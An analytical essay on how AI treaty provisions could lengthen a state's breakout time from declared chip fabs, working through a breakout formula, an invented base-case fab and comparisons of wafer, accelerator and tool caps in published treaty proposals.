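# Treaty provisions that lengthen breakout from declared chipmaking capacity

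## Declared chip fabs and the problem of breakout

A declared fab is a chip factory that a state has reported to a treaty body and opened to that body's inspectors. No treaty yet requires such declarations, but several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would, because the largest AI systems depend on thousands of specialised processors (AI accelerators) that only a handful of factories can make. Inspectors could count every accelerator that leaves those factories, but they could not stop the state from withdrawing from the agreement. A government that withdrew would still have its buildings, machines and engineers, and could use them to make accelerators that no outsider monitors. In arms control this is called breakout, which means openly or quickly turning declared facilities to a forbidden purpose after leaving or breaching an agreement. A treaty cannot prevent breakout,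 but it can slow it by limiting in advance what the declared factories hold, which gives the other parties more time to respond.

States have long declared facilities under arms control agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and more than 700 declared nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. The paper is the fullest draft of an AI treaty so far and comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI.

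### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory that feed it data. The logic die begins as a patch on a silicon wafer, a disc usually 300 millimetres across. Over several months, the fab deposits thin films on the wafer, prints a pattern in a light-sensitive coating, etches the pattern into the film below, and repeats the cycle many times. A scanner does the printing by projecting the circuit pattern from a template, the photomask, onto the wafer. The leading fabs print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners and use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the rest. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical dies, which technicians test before sawing the wafer apart. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is its monthly wafer starts, the number of fresh wafers that enter production.

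The memory comes from a different kind of factory, which thins memory dies, stacks them, and runs vertical connections through the silicon. The resulting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) moves data much faster than ordinary memory chips spread over a circuit board. In a step called advanced packaging, another plant then places one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. This produces a working accelerator, which goes through final tests before another firm builds it into a server. A state that lacks any of these steps can stockpile dies but cannot finish accelerators.

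Few firms do any of this at scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and Scher and colleagues describe much the same bottlenecks. The table's last column compares each step with what a modern phone-processor fab would already have.

| Step | Who dominates it | What a phone-processor fab has |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | No accelerator design or photomasks |
| EUV scanners | ASML, the only maker | The scanners, if its process uses EUV |
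| Logic wafers | TSMC, with around 90% of the most advanced logic | A complete production line |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | None |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | None; phone chips use other packages |

According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips in late 2025 were made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. They add that China's own emerging supply chain already makes some notable AI chips.

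This concentration makes monitoring easier, which is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips from the fabrication plant onward and rely less on finding secret data centres. It also means that fewer states could break out through their fabs. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. A state that withdrew with only a logic fab would soon run short of memory, packaging or spare parts, unless it had built up the missing production steps while still a member.

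### Diversion, secret fabs and breakout

Suppose a party to the treaty has a fab that makes phone processors on a five-nanometre process. The fab is lawful and its output is harmless. Inspectors can confirm this fairly easily, because an accelerator differs from a phone chip in its large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. But the same process can make accelerator dies, and a government that wanted some could produce them in more than one way.

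A state could cheat while remaining in the treaty by diverting chips. The fab's managers might hide a few lots of accelerator wafers among the phone wafers and send the dies to a packaging plant that reports nothing. Or lawfully produced accelerators might disappear on the way to their data centre. Something similar already happens under export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled to China through 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Those chips were diverted after sale, so they are evidence about weak tracking of finished goods more than about fabs. Inspectors can counter diversion by matching wafers in against dies out and tracking each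 accelerator until it is installed at a monitored site.

The government could also leave the phone fab as it is and build another in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They are less confident if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, since a smaller and cruder fab could then be enough. Even so, they argue, a hidden fab would be bigger and easier to find than the hidden data centre it supplied. Tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips would make a secret fab even harder to equip.

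A government can break out openly, using a declared fab that may have passed every inspection. It announces that it is leaving the treaty, the inspectors go home, and engineers load photomasks for an accelerator into the scanners that printed phone processors the week before. Good verification is useful because it helps the other parties know when breakout began and which machines are in the fab, but it can't stop those machines from running. After withdrawal, breakout time is what matters, and it depends on how soon the fab produces its first accelerator and how many more it makes each month.

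In practice the dangers overlap. A government that plans to withdraw could use diverted accelerators as a head start. It can also prepare openly by adding more production lines for phone processors than the market needs. If inspectors find only phone chips on the extra lines, they have found no violation.

### How current proposals treat fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. The most common policies concern chips, with seven proposals calling for a registry of chip locations and six for tracking chip production. Only two, a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) and the draft by Scher and colleagues, include caps on chip production, and only those two include export controls on fab equipment. The other six would monitor chips in some way but set no limit on how many a party may produce. The comparison covers proposals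 with substantial detail on enforcement and leaves out those that deal mainly with institutions or introduce only a single policy, so other proposals may well include a cap.

The gap may arise partly because Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three questions: whether controlled facilities commit violations, whether new chips reach controlled facilities, and whether any hidden capacity exists. A party that complies until the day it withdraws passes on all three. Their fallback for new chips is to halt production, which they consider feasible because so few fabs, packaging plants and HBM producers exist. That seems right for smugglers, but halting production would require coercion if a government has withdrawn and has the fab on its own soil.

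Scher and colleagues take withdrawal more seriously than most. Their draft treaty would ban AI training runs above a set size and gather accelerators into monitored data centres. Article VI lets chip production continue under supervision. It covers the fabrication of logic and HBM, testing, packaging and assembly, and it extends to plants that are only "potentially producing" AI chips, so the phone fab would probably fall under it. Production must stop wherever inspectors cannot track it. The draft's notes mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible. That ban would give up the benefits of new chips in permitted uses, and someone would still have to check that the fabs made only other products.

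The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Council must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Sales of either to states outside the agreement have a presumption of denial. The argument for treating equipment more strictly is that a fab turns out chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few, so a shipment of chips has a fairly short effect on what a country can do. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain under the treaty's protection, and then leaves with it.

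That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't settle how the draft would treat a fab that makes phone chips. Another paragraph of the same article lets parties trade equipment for advanced non-AI chips among themselves without restriction. A scanner that prints phone processors on a five-nanometre process can also print accelerators, so the restriction depends on how the treaty separates AI from non-AI equipment. The draft leaves the precise definitions of AI chip production facilities and relevant hardware to a future annex. If the buyer's stated purpose determines how equipment is classified, a party could equip a large fab for phones and never come before the Council. The rule on transfers also does little about machines that a party owned when it joined, and the states with the most such machines are the ones whose membership matters most.

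Article VI addresses breakout by name. Its last paragraph allows the Executive Council to limit the total number of AI chips made each year, so that parties can replace ageing chips and expand modestly without building up a stock that would shorten the path to superintelligence after withdrawal. The paragraph refers to excess production capacity, but the limit applies to production, so a fab that makes phone chips and no AI chips could double its wafer starts without coming closer to the limit. Another article might limit the quality of fabs. According to MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the draft, the article on research would restrict work on new fabrication methods for AI chips.

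The draft's remaining protection applies when a party withdraws. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, must either hand over its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision in both cases. Compliance would leave a state with no fab to break out with, but it is hard to see why a state bent on breakout would comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the demand goes further than the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in past treaties, and they cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons through years of sanctions. They also mention devices that parties might add, such as mutual kill switches in data centres and chips that stop working unless several governments renew a licence. These would work on accelerators made under the treaty, but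 a state that had left could use its fabs to make new ones without the locks.

If the leaving state keeps its equipment, other governments can only coerce it, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities, which the draft expressly permits. Governments need time to agree on such steps, and they have only as long as breakout takes.

Fabs may not be the fastest route to breakout, however. A country that withdraws could seize the accelerators already running in its monitored data centres and use them long before a converted fab produced its first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that existing chips make breakout time too short. They write that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might extend it to a decade or more. They don't propose this because they want to keep the uses of present AI, and they trust in verification and the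 political will to enforce. Slowing down the fabs therefore helps most where an agreement has also dealt with the installed chips, or where the withdrawing country would need many more accelerators than it already has to alarm other parties.

Some planners would let the supply of chips keep growing. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how this would work, though he speaks only for himself and wrote only parts of the scenario. The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and they send auditors into the factories to check compliance. Every new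 AI chip goes to a "whitesite", a data centre that the other side may inspect. Existing chips go there too, once investigators have traced them through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of them.

These are defences against diversion and hidden stock. Alexander's outline of Plan A includes no cap on fabs, and the plan's sympathisers disagree about whether an agreement should limit the supply of chips. Alexander names collapse of the agreement as the biggest risk of moving too slowly. He points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026, and to the short life of the nuclear agreement with Iran. A collapse in the mid-2030s would leave each side with whatever fabs it had built by then. Alexander reports a calculation that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% of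 chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Neither he nor the AI Futures Project, in its announcement of the plan, gives such a figure for a country that keeps its declared fabs and stops admitting the auditors.

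## How breakout time is calculated

Breakout time runs from a government's decision to break out until it has a dangerous number of accelerators packaged and ready to install. The calculation is short:

T = d + (Q − S) / R

T is the breakout time in months, and d is the wait for the first new accelerator. Q is the breakout quantity, the number of accelerators that other parties regard as dangerous outside the agreement. S is the stock the country already has at its disposal, and R is the number it finishes each month once production is running. R is the lowest of the monthly rates for logic dies, memory and packaging, so a country that can make dies for 400,000 accelerators a month but package only 50,000 has an R of 50,000.

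Treaty provisions on chipmaking lengthen breakout time by changing d, R or S. A cap on wafer output lowers R, sealed storage for surplus machines increases d, and a stockpile limit keeps S down. None of these provisions sets Q, which is a judgement about how many accelerators would be dangerous. The formula applies only while S is smaller than Q. Once a country has Q accelerators, it needs no fab and its breakout time is zero, but if it is even one short, it must still wait d months for that one.

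American negotiators used the same arithmetic for Iran, whose breakout time they wanted to lengthen from two or three months to about twelve. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) explains that they used the number and type of Iran's centrifuges (which determine R) and its stock of low-enriched uranium (S) to calculate how soon it could have about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium (Q).

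### An invented base case

Suppose a declared fab with a five-nanometre process starts 10,000 wafers a month. The fab and most of its numbers are fictional, but they give every provision the same starting point. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the organisation's estimates of chip component supply, puts world output of three- and five-nanometre wafers at nearly 1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, so this fab would have less than 3% of the total.

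The fab switches to a die the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, which measures 814 mm² according to TechPowerUp, a hardware site that cites Nvidia's white paper. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by 814 gives almost 87 dies, but rectangles do not fill a circle. A common approximation subtracts the partial dies along the edge:

π × 150² / 814 − π × 300 / √(2 × 814) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

If 70% of the 63 candidates work, each wafer yields 44 good dies, and the fab produces 440,000 a month. Suppose that each accelerator uses one die, that memory and packaging keep pace, that the country has no stock, and that other parties regard a million accelerators as dangerous. Allow two months to make photomasks and qualify the line for the new product, then four to process the first wafers and package the dies. Then:

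T = 6 + (1,000,000 − 0) / 440,000 = 6 + 2.3 = 8.3 months

Almost three quarters of this breakout time is spent waiting for the fab to start running, because production is fast after that. In one month, the fab would make as many accelerators as Epoch AI estimates Google added of its own design in the first quarter of 2026 (441,000).

### Replacing the guesses

The time a wafer spends in the fab depends mostly on the number of patterned layers. *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the electronics trade association ECIA, gives 1 to 1.5 days per layer, with 80 to 85 layers for a seven-nanometre chip and perhaps 100 for a five-nanometre one. EUV reduces the number of layers, so 80 to 100 is a fair range here, or 80 to 150 days in the fab. The guide adds four to eight weeks for assembly and testing, but accelerators take longer than ordinary chips. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing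 and dicing the wafer and about eight more for packaging and final assembly and tests. Fab time plus Epoch AI's figures comes to 4.7 to 7.7 months, so the four months in the base case assume rushed production. With the longer times, T becomes 9.0 to 12.0 months.

The figure of 1 to 1.5 days is probably old. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives it in almost the same words, and ECIA's guide describes five-nanometre production as still to come, although TSMC had planned it for the first half of 2020. *From Latency to Reaction*, published by the chip equipment industry association SEMI, finds that average fab cycle times have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, which would nearly double them in five years. But wafers spend much of their time queueing between machines. A government that cancelled every other order could move its accelerator wafers to the front of the queue,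 so commercial averages may overstate the delay in an emergency.

The two months for photomasks and qualification are a guess, but the total delay can be roughly checked against a real case. In 2025 American export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 accelerator to China, and TSMC moved the production lines to other customers' chips. When the US government relented in July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). The Standard's *Nvidia's China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports* gives the same figure for making new chips from scratch.

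This is close to what a converted phone fab would face, except that Nvidia already had a proven design and the most experienced manufacturer in the world. Nvidia also had to find capacity and memory in a crowded market, whereas a government could requisition whatever was on its own soil. Huang gave his estimate at a media event, before anyone had timed a restart. If d is nine months, T is 11.3.

### Yield and ramp

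Large dies fail more often than small ones. According to Cutress (2020), *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, foundries count defects per square centimetre and usually regard anything below 0.5 as good. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, so the share of good dies, or yield, is e^(−die area × defect density). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 100 mm² phone processor would have a yield of 90% and an 814 mm² accelerator die only 44%. At 0.5, the phone processor's yield would fall to 61% and the accelerator's to 2%, or about one good die per wafer.

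A government that seized a fab with good yields on phone chips could therefore get lower yields than it expected on large dies. The effect is strongest when a process is new. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* describes a test chip of about 18 mm² with an average yield of 80%. At the same defect density, practically no dies of 814 mm² would have been free of defects. Designers reduce the losses by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Epoch AI puts yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with larger dies yielding less. Raising the yield from 50% to 85% shortens T in the base case from 9.2 months to 7.9. Packaging failures add at most about a tenth of a month, because 95% to 99% of packages survive the mature version of TSMC's packaging process.

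The formula assumes that the fab goes from no output to full output as soon as the delay ends. If output instead climbs steadily to R over r months, the fab makes half as much during this ramp as it would have at full output, which adds r/2 months to T. If the country reaches its target before the ramp ends, the production time is √(2r(Q − S)/R) instead. In the base case, a three-month ramp raises T from 8.3 to 9.8 months, a six-month ramp to 11.2 and a year-long ramp to 13.4.

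A year may be about right for a fab that needs new equipment. Global Semi Research, an analyst newsletter, describes a TSMC plan to refit part of a fab and add 25,000 three-nanometre wafers a month within a year, using the existing workforce and cleanroom. A fab that already runs the right process should need less time. Packaging capacity has also grown quickly, though at an experienced manufacturer. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

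### The slowest step

The changes so far have moved T by a few months, but a shortage of memory or packaging could lengthen it by years. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The base case's 440,000 a month is therefore an upper limit that few countries could approach.

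China is the nearest real example of a country making accelerators largely by itself. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites public reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry, made about 200,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would make about 400,000 in 2025, but says these figures may be too low. At 400,000 a year, or 33,000 a month, a million accelerators would take 30 months to make, and T would be 36 months. These chips are also less capable than Nvidia's best, so a million of them would alarm other parties less.

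The slowest step changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI, packaging capacity was almost fully used in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased as TSMC expanded, while HBM became scarcer. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* describes the same shift from packaging to memory in the first half of 2026. Logic can also run short. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand* (2025) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the company's capacity was about three times too small. The limit also depends on the product. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80, so a country short of memory could finish more than three times as many accelerators by choosing the older design. An inspectorate would have to recalculate R whenever any of this changed.

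The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the base case alone.

| Assumption | New value | T in months |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | | 8.3 |
| Die yield | 85% to 50% | 7.9 to 9.2 |
| Processing and packaging | 4.7 to 7.7 months | 9.0 to 12.0 |
| Whole delay | 9 months, as for the H20 | 11.3 |
| Ramp to full output | 6 to 12 months | 11.2 to 13.4 |
| Output rate | 33,000 a month | 36 |
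| Breakout quantity | 100,000 to 10 million | 6.2 to 28.7 |

Several errors can also shift T in the same direction. With 50% yield, the slowest processing time and a six-month ramp, T is almost 16 months, twice the base case, even if memory and packaging are plentiful.

### Choosing the breakout quantity

An inspector can count scanners, but Q depends on which threat the observer is worried about. For a single dangerous training run, Q can be estimated from the run's training compute, which is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, it completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in three months. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this figure gives Q, the number of chips needed to finish the run in that time.

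In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposed treaties, the strict limits on the size of a run range from 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, through 10^25 in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, to 10^27 in two others. On the assumptions above, those limits correspond to about 300, 3,000 and 300,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would also monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. These thresholds mark where prohibition or monitoring begins, and a prudent drafter would set them well below the point of danger. Nobody knows how many chips would be needed for breakout, which Scher and colleagues describe as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it.

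An observer who fears losing a race will compare Q with what everyone else has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the base case of one million would be about 5% of the total. It would also be five times the size of Colossus, the largest AI cluster in the world in mid-2025, according to Just Security. Who owns the chips also matters. The same article reports that the United States planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, most of them for data centres run by American companies. Washington would presumably react very differently if a country that had just expelled its inspectors held half a million chips. Better software will also lower everyone's Q over time.

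Hidden chips set a practical floor on Q. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they estimate that around a million chips may remain unaccounted for worldwide. An observer who thinks 50,000 accelerators are dangerous must accept that a country might already have them, in which case slowing its fabs gains nothing. The base case sets S at zero, which is generous to the inspectors. Limits on fabs are most useful when Q is well above the number of chips a country could hide.

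### After the accelerators are packaged

Breakout time is counted only to a point before packaged accelerators are installed in servers and connected to power, cooling and a network, although they cannot train anything until then. The count stops early because provisions on chipmaking have no further effect once the chips exist, and finished accelerators are easy to disperse or hide. Nuclear analysts stop at a similar point. They count the time to make enough fissile material for a bomb, although the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports estimates that Iran would need a further year or more to make a usable weapon.

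The remaining work may not delay an AI project by much, since builders can start on a data centre the day the government decides to break out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites construction times of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. A million H100s would need about one gigawatt. If the country began a single site of that size immediately, the accelerators in the base case would be ready almost four months before the site was. The country could avoid the wait by using several smaller sites or its existing monitored data centres.

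The other parties can see construction on this scale. The Arms Control Association notes that the later steps of building a bomb are easier to hide than enrichment. For AI, the later steps may be harder to hide, because satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts. The other parties may therefore be able to use the months after T to respond, but a treaty shouldn't count on those months if the country has empty halls with working power connections.

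### Can one number carry the argument?

The main objection to breakout time is that a single figure hides uncertainty and assumes a rush in which nothing goes wrong. The Iran debate showed that experts could easily disagree about every term in the calculation. In *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published by the Belfer Center, Alan Kuperman disputed the American government's assumptions about how many centrifuges Iran could use, how much enriched uranium it would start with, and how much it would need for a bomb. An Iranian study calculated much longer times. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, it did so by counting only half the installed centrifuges and ignoring the existing stock of enriched uranium. A party to an AI treaty could make its breakout time look longer in the same way,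 by leaving idle scanners out of R.

T is too short when calculated for a flawless rush, because machines break down and engineers may refuse to work or leave the country. Secret preparation, however, shortens the time other parties have to respond. If the government quietly makes its photomasks and qualifies the process before it withdraws, the other parties see only the last 6.3 of the 8.3 months. Warning time depends on when they notice, which a calculation that starts with the decision to break out doesn't include.

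Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran's fell considerably after 2019, while the US State Department still judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Breakout is also rare. Only one country had broken out to build a bomb in almost 70 years, according to an article from the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group. According to the same article, opponents of a deal used breakout time to demand so few centrifuges that Iran would probably refuse, while Iranian hardliners insisted on more than any American negotiator could accept.

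These are good reasons not to judge a treaty by a particular value of T, but weaker reasons to stop calculating it. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* concedes that a dash for one bomb might be unrealistic, then considers whether a deal would improve on the present position, and for how long. Answering that means comparing T with and without the deal, and much of the uncertainty cancels out in the comparison. A provision that adds three months to d adds three months to T whether yield is 50% or 85%, and whether Q is 300,000 or three million.

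A provision that halves R is harder to judge, because its value depends on how many accelerators the country still has to make. It adds 0.7 months if Q is 300,000, 2.3 months in the base case, and 6.8 months if Q is three million. With the base case's fab, it adds more time than the provision that adds three months to d if Q is above 1.3 million. Two governments that agree on every fact about the fab could therefore rank the provisions differently if they disagree about how many accelerators are dangerous.

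## Caps on wafer output and installed tools

A treaty could cap chipmaking by limiting the accelerators a country makes, the wafers its fabs start, the tools installed in those fabs, or the maximum output of those tools. On the day the treaty takes effect, all four caps could allow the same production. Their effects differ after withdrawal, when the government stops observing production limits and is constrained only by its equipment.

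The base-case fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and could turn them into 440,000 accelerator dies. A ban on accelerators wouldn't affect it, because it makes phone processors. A cap of 2,500 wafer starts a month would cut its output by three quarters, but the idle machines would stay in the cleanroom. After withdrawal, technicians could restart them while other engineers made the photomasks and qualified the process, so the restart would probably fit inside the six-month delay. If so, the fab would run at full rate after the delay, and T would still be 8.3 months.

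Suppose instead that three quarters of the tools have left the building and the government can't quickly get them back. The remaining tools can make only 110,000 dies a month:

T = 6 + 1,000,000 / 110,000 = 6 + 9.1 = 15.1 months

A cap that removes three quarters of the fab's logic tools adds 6.8 months to breakout time. Shallower cuts add much less, because production time is inversely proportional to the rate of output. Removing half the tools gives a breakout time of 10.5 months, and removing nine tenths gives 28.7 months. A cap that only stops the fab from growing achieves little here, since doubling its tools would shorten breakout time only to 7.1 months. These figures assume that logic is the slowest step. If the country could package only 50,000 accelerators a month, removing three quarters of its logic tools would not change the breakout time.

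Limits on production still have some value. A cap on accelerator production limits the stock a country holds when it leaves the treaty. A cap on wafer starts may also reduce capacity over the years, since few companies will pay to maintain idle machines and keep their operators. But a government that wanted to keep the option of breakout could pay them to do it.

### What the existing proposals would cap

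Both published proposals with production caps would limit the number of finished chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries or blocs divide quotas for high-performance AI chips among their manufacturers. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. They would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its licence, or its access to lithography tools and design software.

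The proposal doesn't specify how large the quotas would be or how they would be divided. It lists the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of quota-setters, but not China. One of its models is the American system of annual quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on projected legitimate use. Another is OPEC, the oil producers' group. OPEC is an awkward precedent for preventing breakout because members that cut output keep their wells and can reopen them when they abandon the quota.

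Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a register of critical equipment, which could include EUV scanners, ion implanters, inspection tools, and machines for making HBM and advanced packages. Inspectors would need much the same register to enforce a cap on installed tools. However, the proposed register is meant to detect illicit production, and the proposal does not limit how many registered tools a party may own. The sample list also omits DUV scanners, which print most of the layers even in a leading fab.

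The cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is optional. The Executive Council would have to adopt it by consensus, so either the United States or China could block it. The draft gives no number for the cap and no method for dividing it among the parties. It leaves open whether to count chips individually or by computing power, although it defines a unit of computing power, the H100-equivalent, for use elsewhere. If inspectors counted individual chips, a manufacturer could stay under the cap while making each chip more powerful.

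Another paragraph of the draft treaty could remove capacity from monitoring altogether. When a monitored plant is repurposed, the treaty's technical body oversees the change and, if satisfied, stops monitoring the plant. An accelerator fab that switched to phone processors would still have all its tools. The technical body's power to keep monitoring it would depend on definitions that the draft leaves to an annex.

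### Measuring installed capacity

A cap on capacity needs an agreed way to calculate it. Each party would declare its major tools by type, model, serial number and location, and inspectors would work out how many wafers those tools could process. For scanners the calculation is:

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime / exposures per wafer

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses this method for an EUV scanner that processes 160 wafers an hour and works 84% of the time. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, one scanner can support about 60,000 finished wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. The base-case fab would therefore need only two scanners. Inspectors could count them easily, but two scanners can't be cut to a quarter, so a cut of that size would have to apply to the fab's more numerous tools or to several fabs together.

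The parties could argue about most of the terms. The number of exposures depends on the process, and it has grown. According to *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017), a wafer normally goes through lithography 20 to 30 times, while figures from the trade association ECIA imply 80 to 100 layers for recent chips. If engineers made accelerators with 15 EUV exposures instead of 20, the same scanners could support a third more wafers. A treaty would need a reference process for each kind of fab, and companies may object to revealing the details.

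Uptime is uncertain too, because a government in a hurry can postpone maintenance. Even in peacetime, a fab can exceed its stated capacity. TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was running at 102.8% of capacity. An overrun of that size would shorten the 15.1 months by only about a week, so it isn't worth a long negotiation.

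Counting scanners alone could produce a much larger error, because a fab runs no faster than its slowest type of tool. China's leading foundry, SMIC, owns equipment that it can't yet use. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, says in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* that the company bought some key tools in advance and may not yet have the supporting equipment. Inspectors who counted only the key tools would overestimate what SMIC could make. If they instead estimated capacity from the slowest type, a party could own a surplus of every other type and need only one shipment to increase output greatly. Separate limits on each major type of tool would prevent this, though inspectors would have much more to count.

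Inspectors would also need to know whether a party had declared every tool it owned. Purchase records are a good check on EUV scanners, because ASML is the only supplier and inspectors can compare its deliveries with the party's declaration. The records are less reliable for tools that several firms make, especially if some of those firms are in the country under inspection.

Electricity records mainly show whether a fab is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using them with satellite images to verify that a fab has shut down. The records might also reveal that a fab is running more than its declared output requires. But an idle machine uses little power, so inspectors would have to enter the building to find working spare tools.

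### The trouble with commercial data

Negotiators would probably begin with the databases that the chip industry already buys, but these differ on basic facts. The OECD's *The chip landscape* compares data from SEMI, the equipment industry association, with data from the research firm TechInsights. Samsung's foundry business advertises processes at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14 and 28 nanometres, among others. SEMI lists 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28, while TechInsights lists 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 and 65. The TechInsights data are a year older, but that can hardly explain why SEMI doesn't list a 5-nanometre process.

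The databases also treat individual fabs differently. SEMI gives each fab one node, often the most advanced it can run, so a plant that SEMI records as 40 nm may appear in TechInsights with capacity divided among 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm. The OECD concludes that recording one node per fab tends to overestimate capacity at the fab's smallest node. It also thinks its estimate of China's total capacity is probably too low, because companies there have little incentive to be open about their capacity.

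Tom's Hardware reports an even wider disagreement about China's most advanced fabs. Nikkei put their output at under 20,000 wafer starts a month, while the analysis firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to approach 50,000 in 2025. The two figures may cover different processes. If a treaty let China keep a quarter of this capacity, and each wafer yielded 44 good dies as in the base case, T would be 10.5 months with a baseline of 20,000 wafers a month and 7.8 months with a baseline of 50,000, a difference of almost three months.

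A cap set as a share of existing capacity would encourage governments to exaggerate what they had before the treaty. A cap set at a fixed number of tools avoids this, but gives them a reason to hide tools above the limit. Hiding tools is probably harder than inflating an estimate, and inspectors have a better chance of proving it, so the fixed number looks safer.

### Faster scanners and replacement tools

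A count of tools also becomes a less accurate measure of capacity as the tools improve. ASML has shown that it can raise the power of its EUV light source from 600 to 1,000 watts, which shortens each exposure. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) reports ASML's forecast that each machine could process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220 now. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, chipmakers could get the extra output from the same cleanroom area. Van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026) puts the eventual rate at 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

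The table shows how a 50% increase would change T if scanners limited the fab's output and its other tools could keep up. The wafer limit is 2,500 wafers a month, and the tool limit allows a quarter of the original tools.

| What the cap counts | T with present scanners | T with scanners 50% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators made | 8.3 months | 7.5 months |
| Wafers started | 8.3 months | 7.5 months |
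| Tools installed | 15.1 months | 12.1 months |
| Greatest possible output | 15.1 months | 15.1 months |

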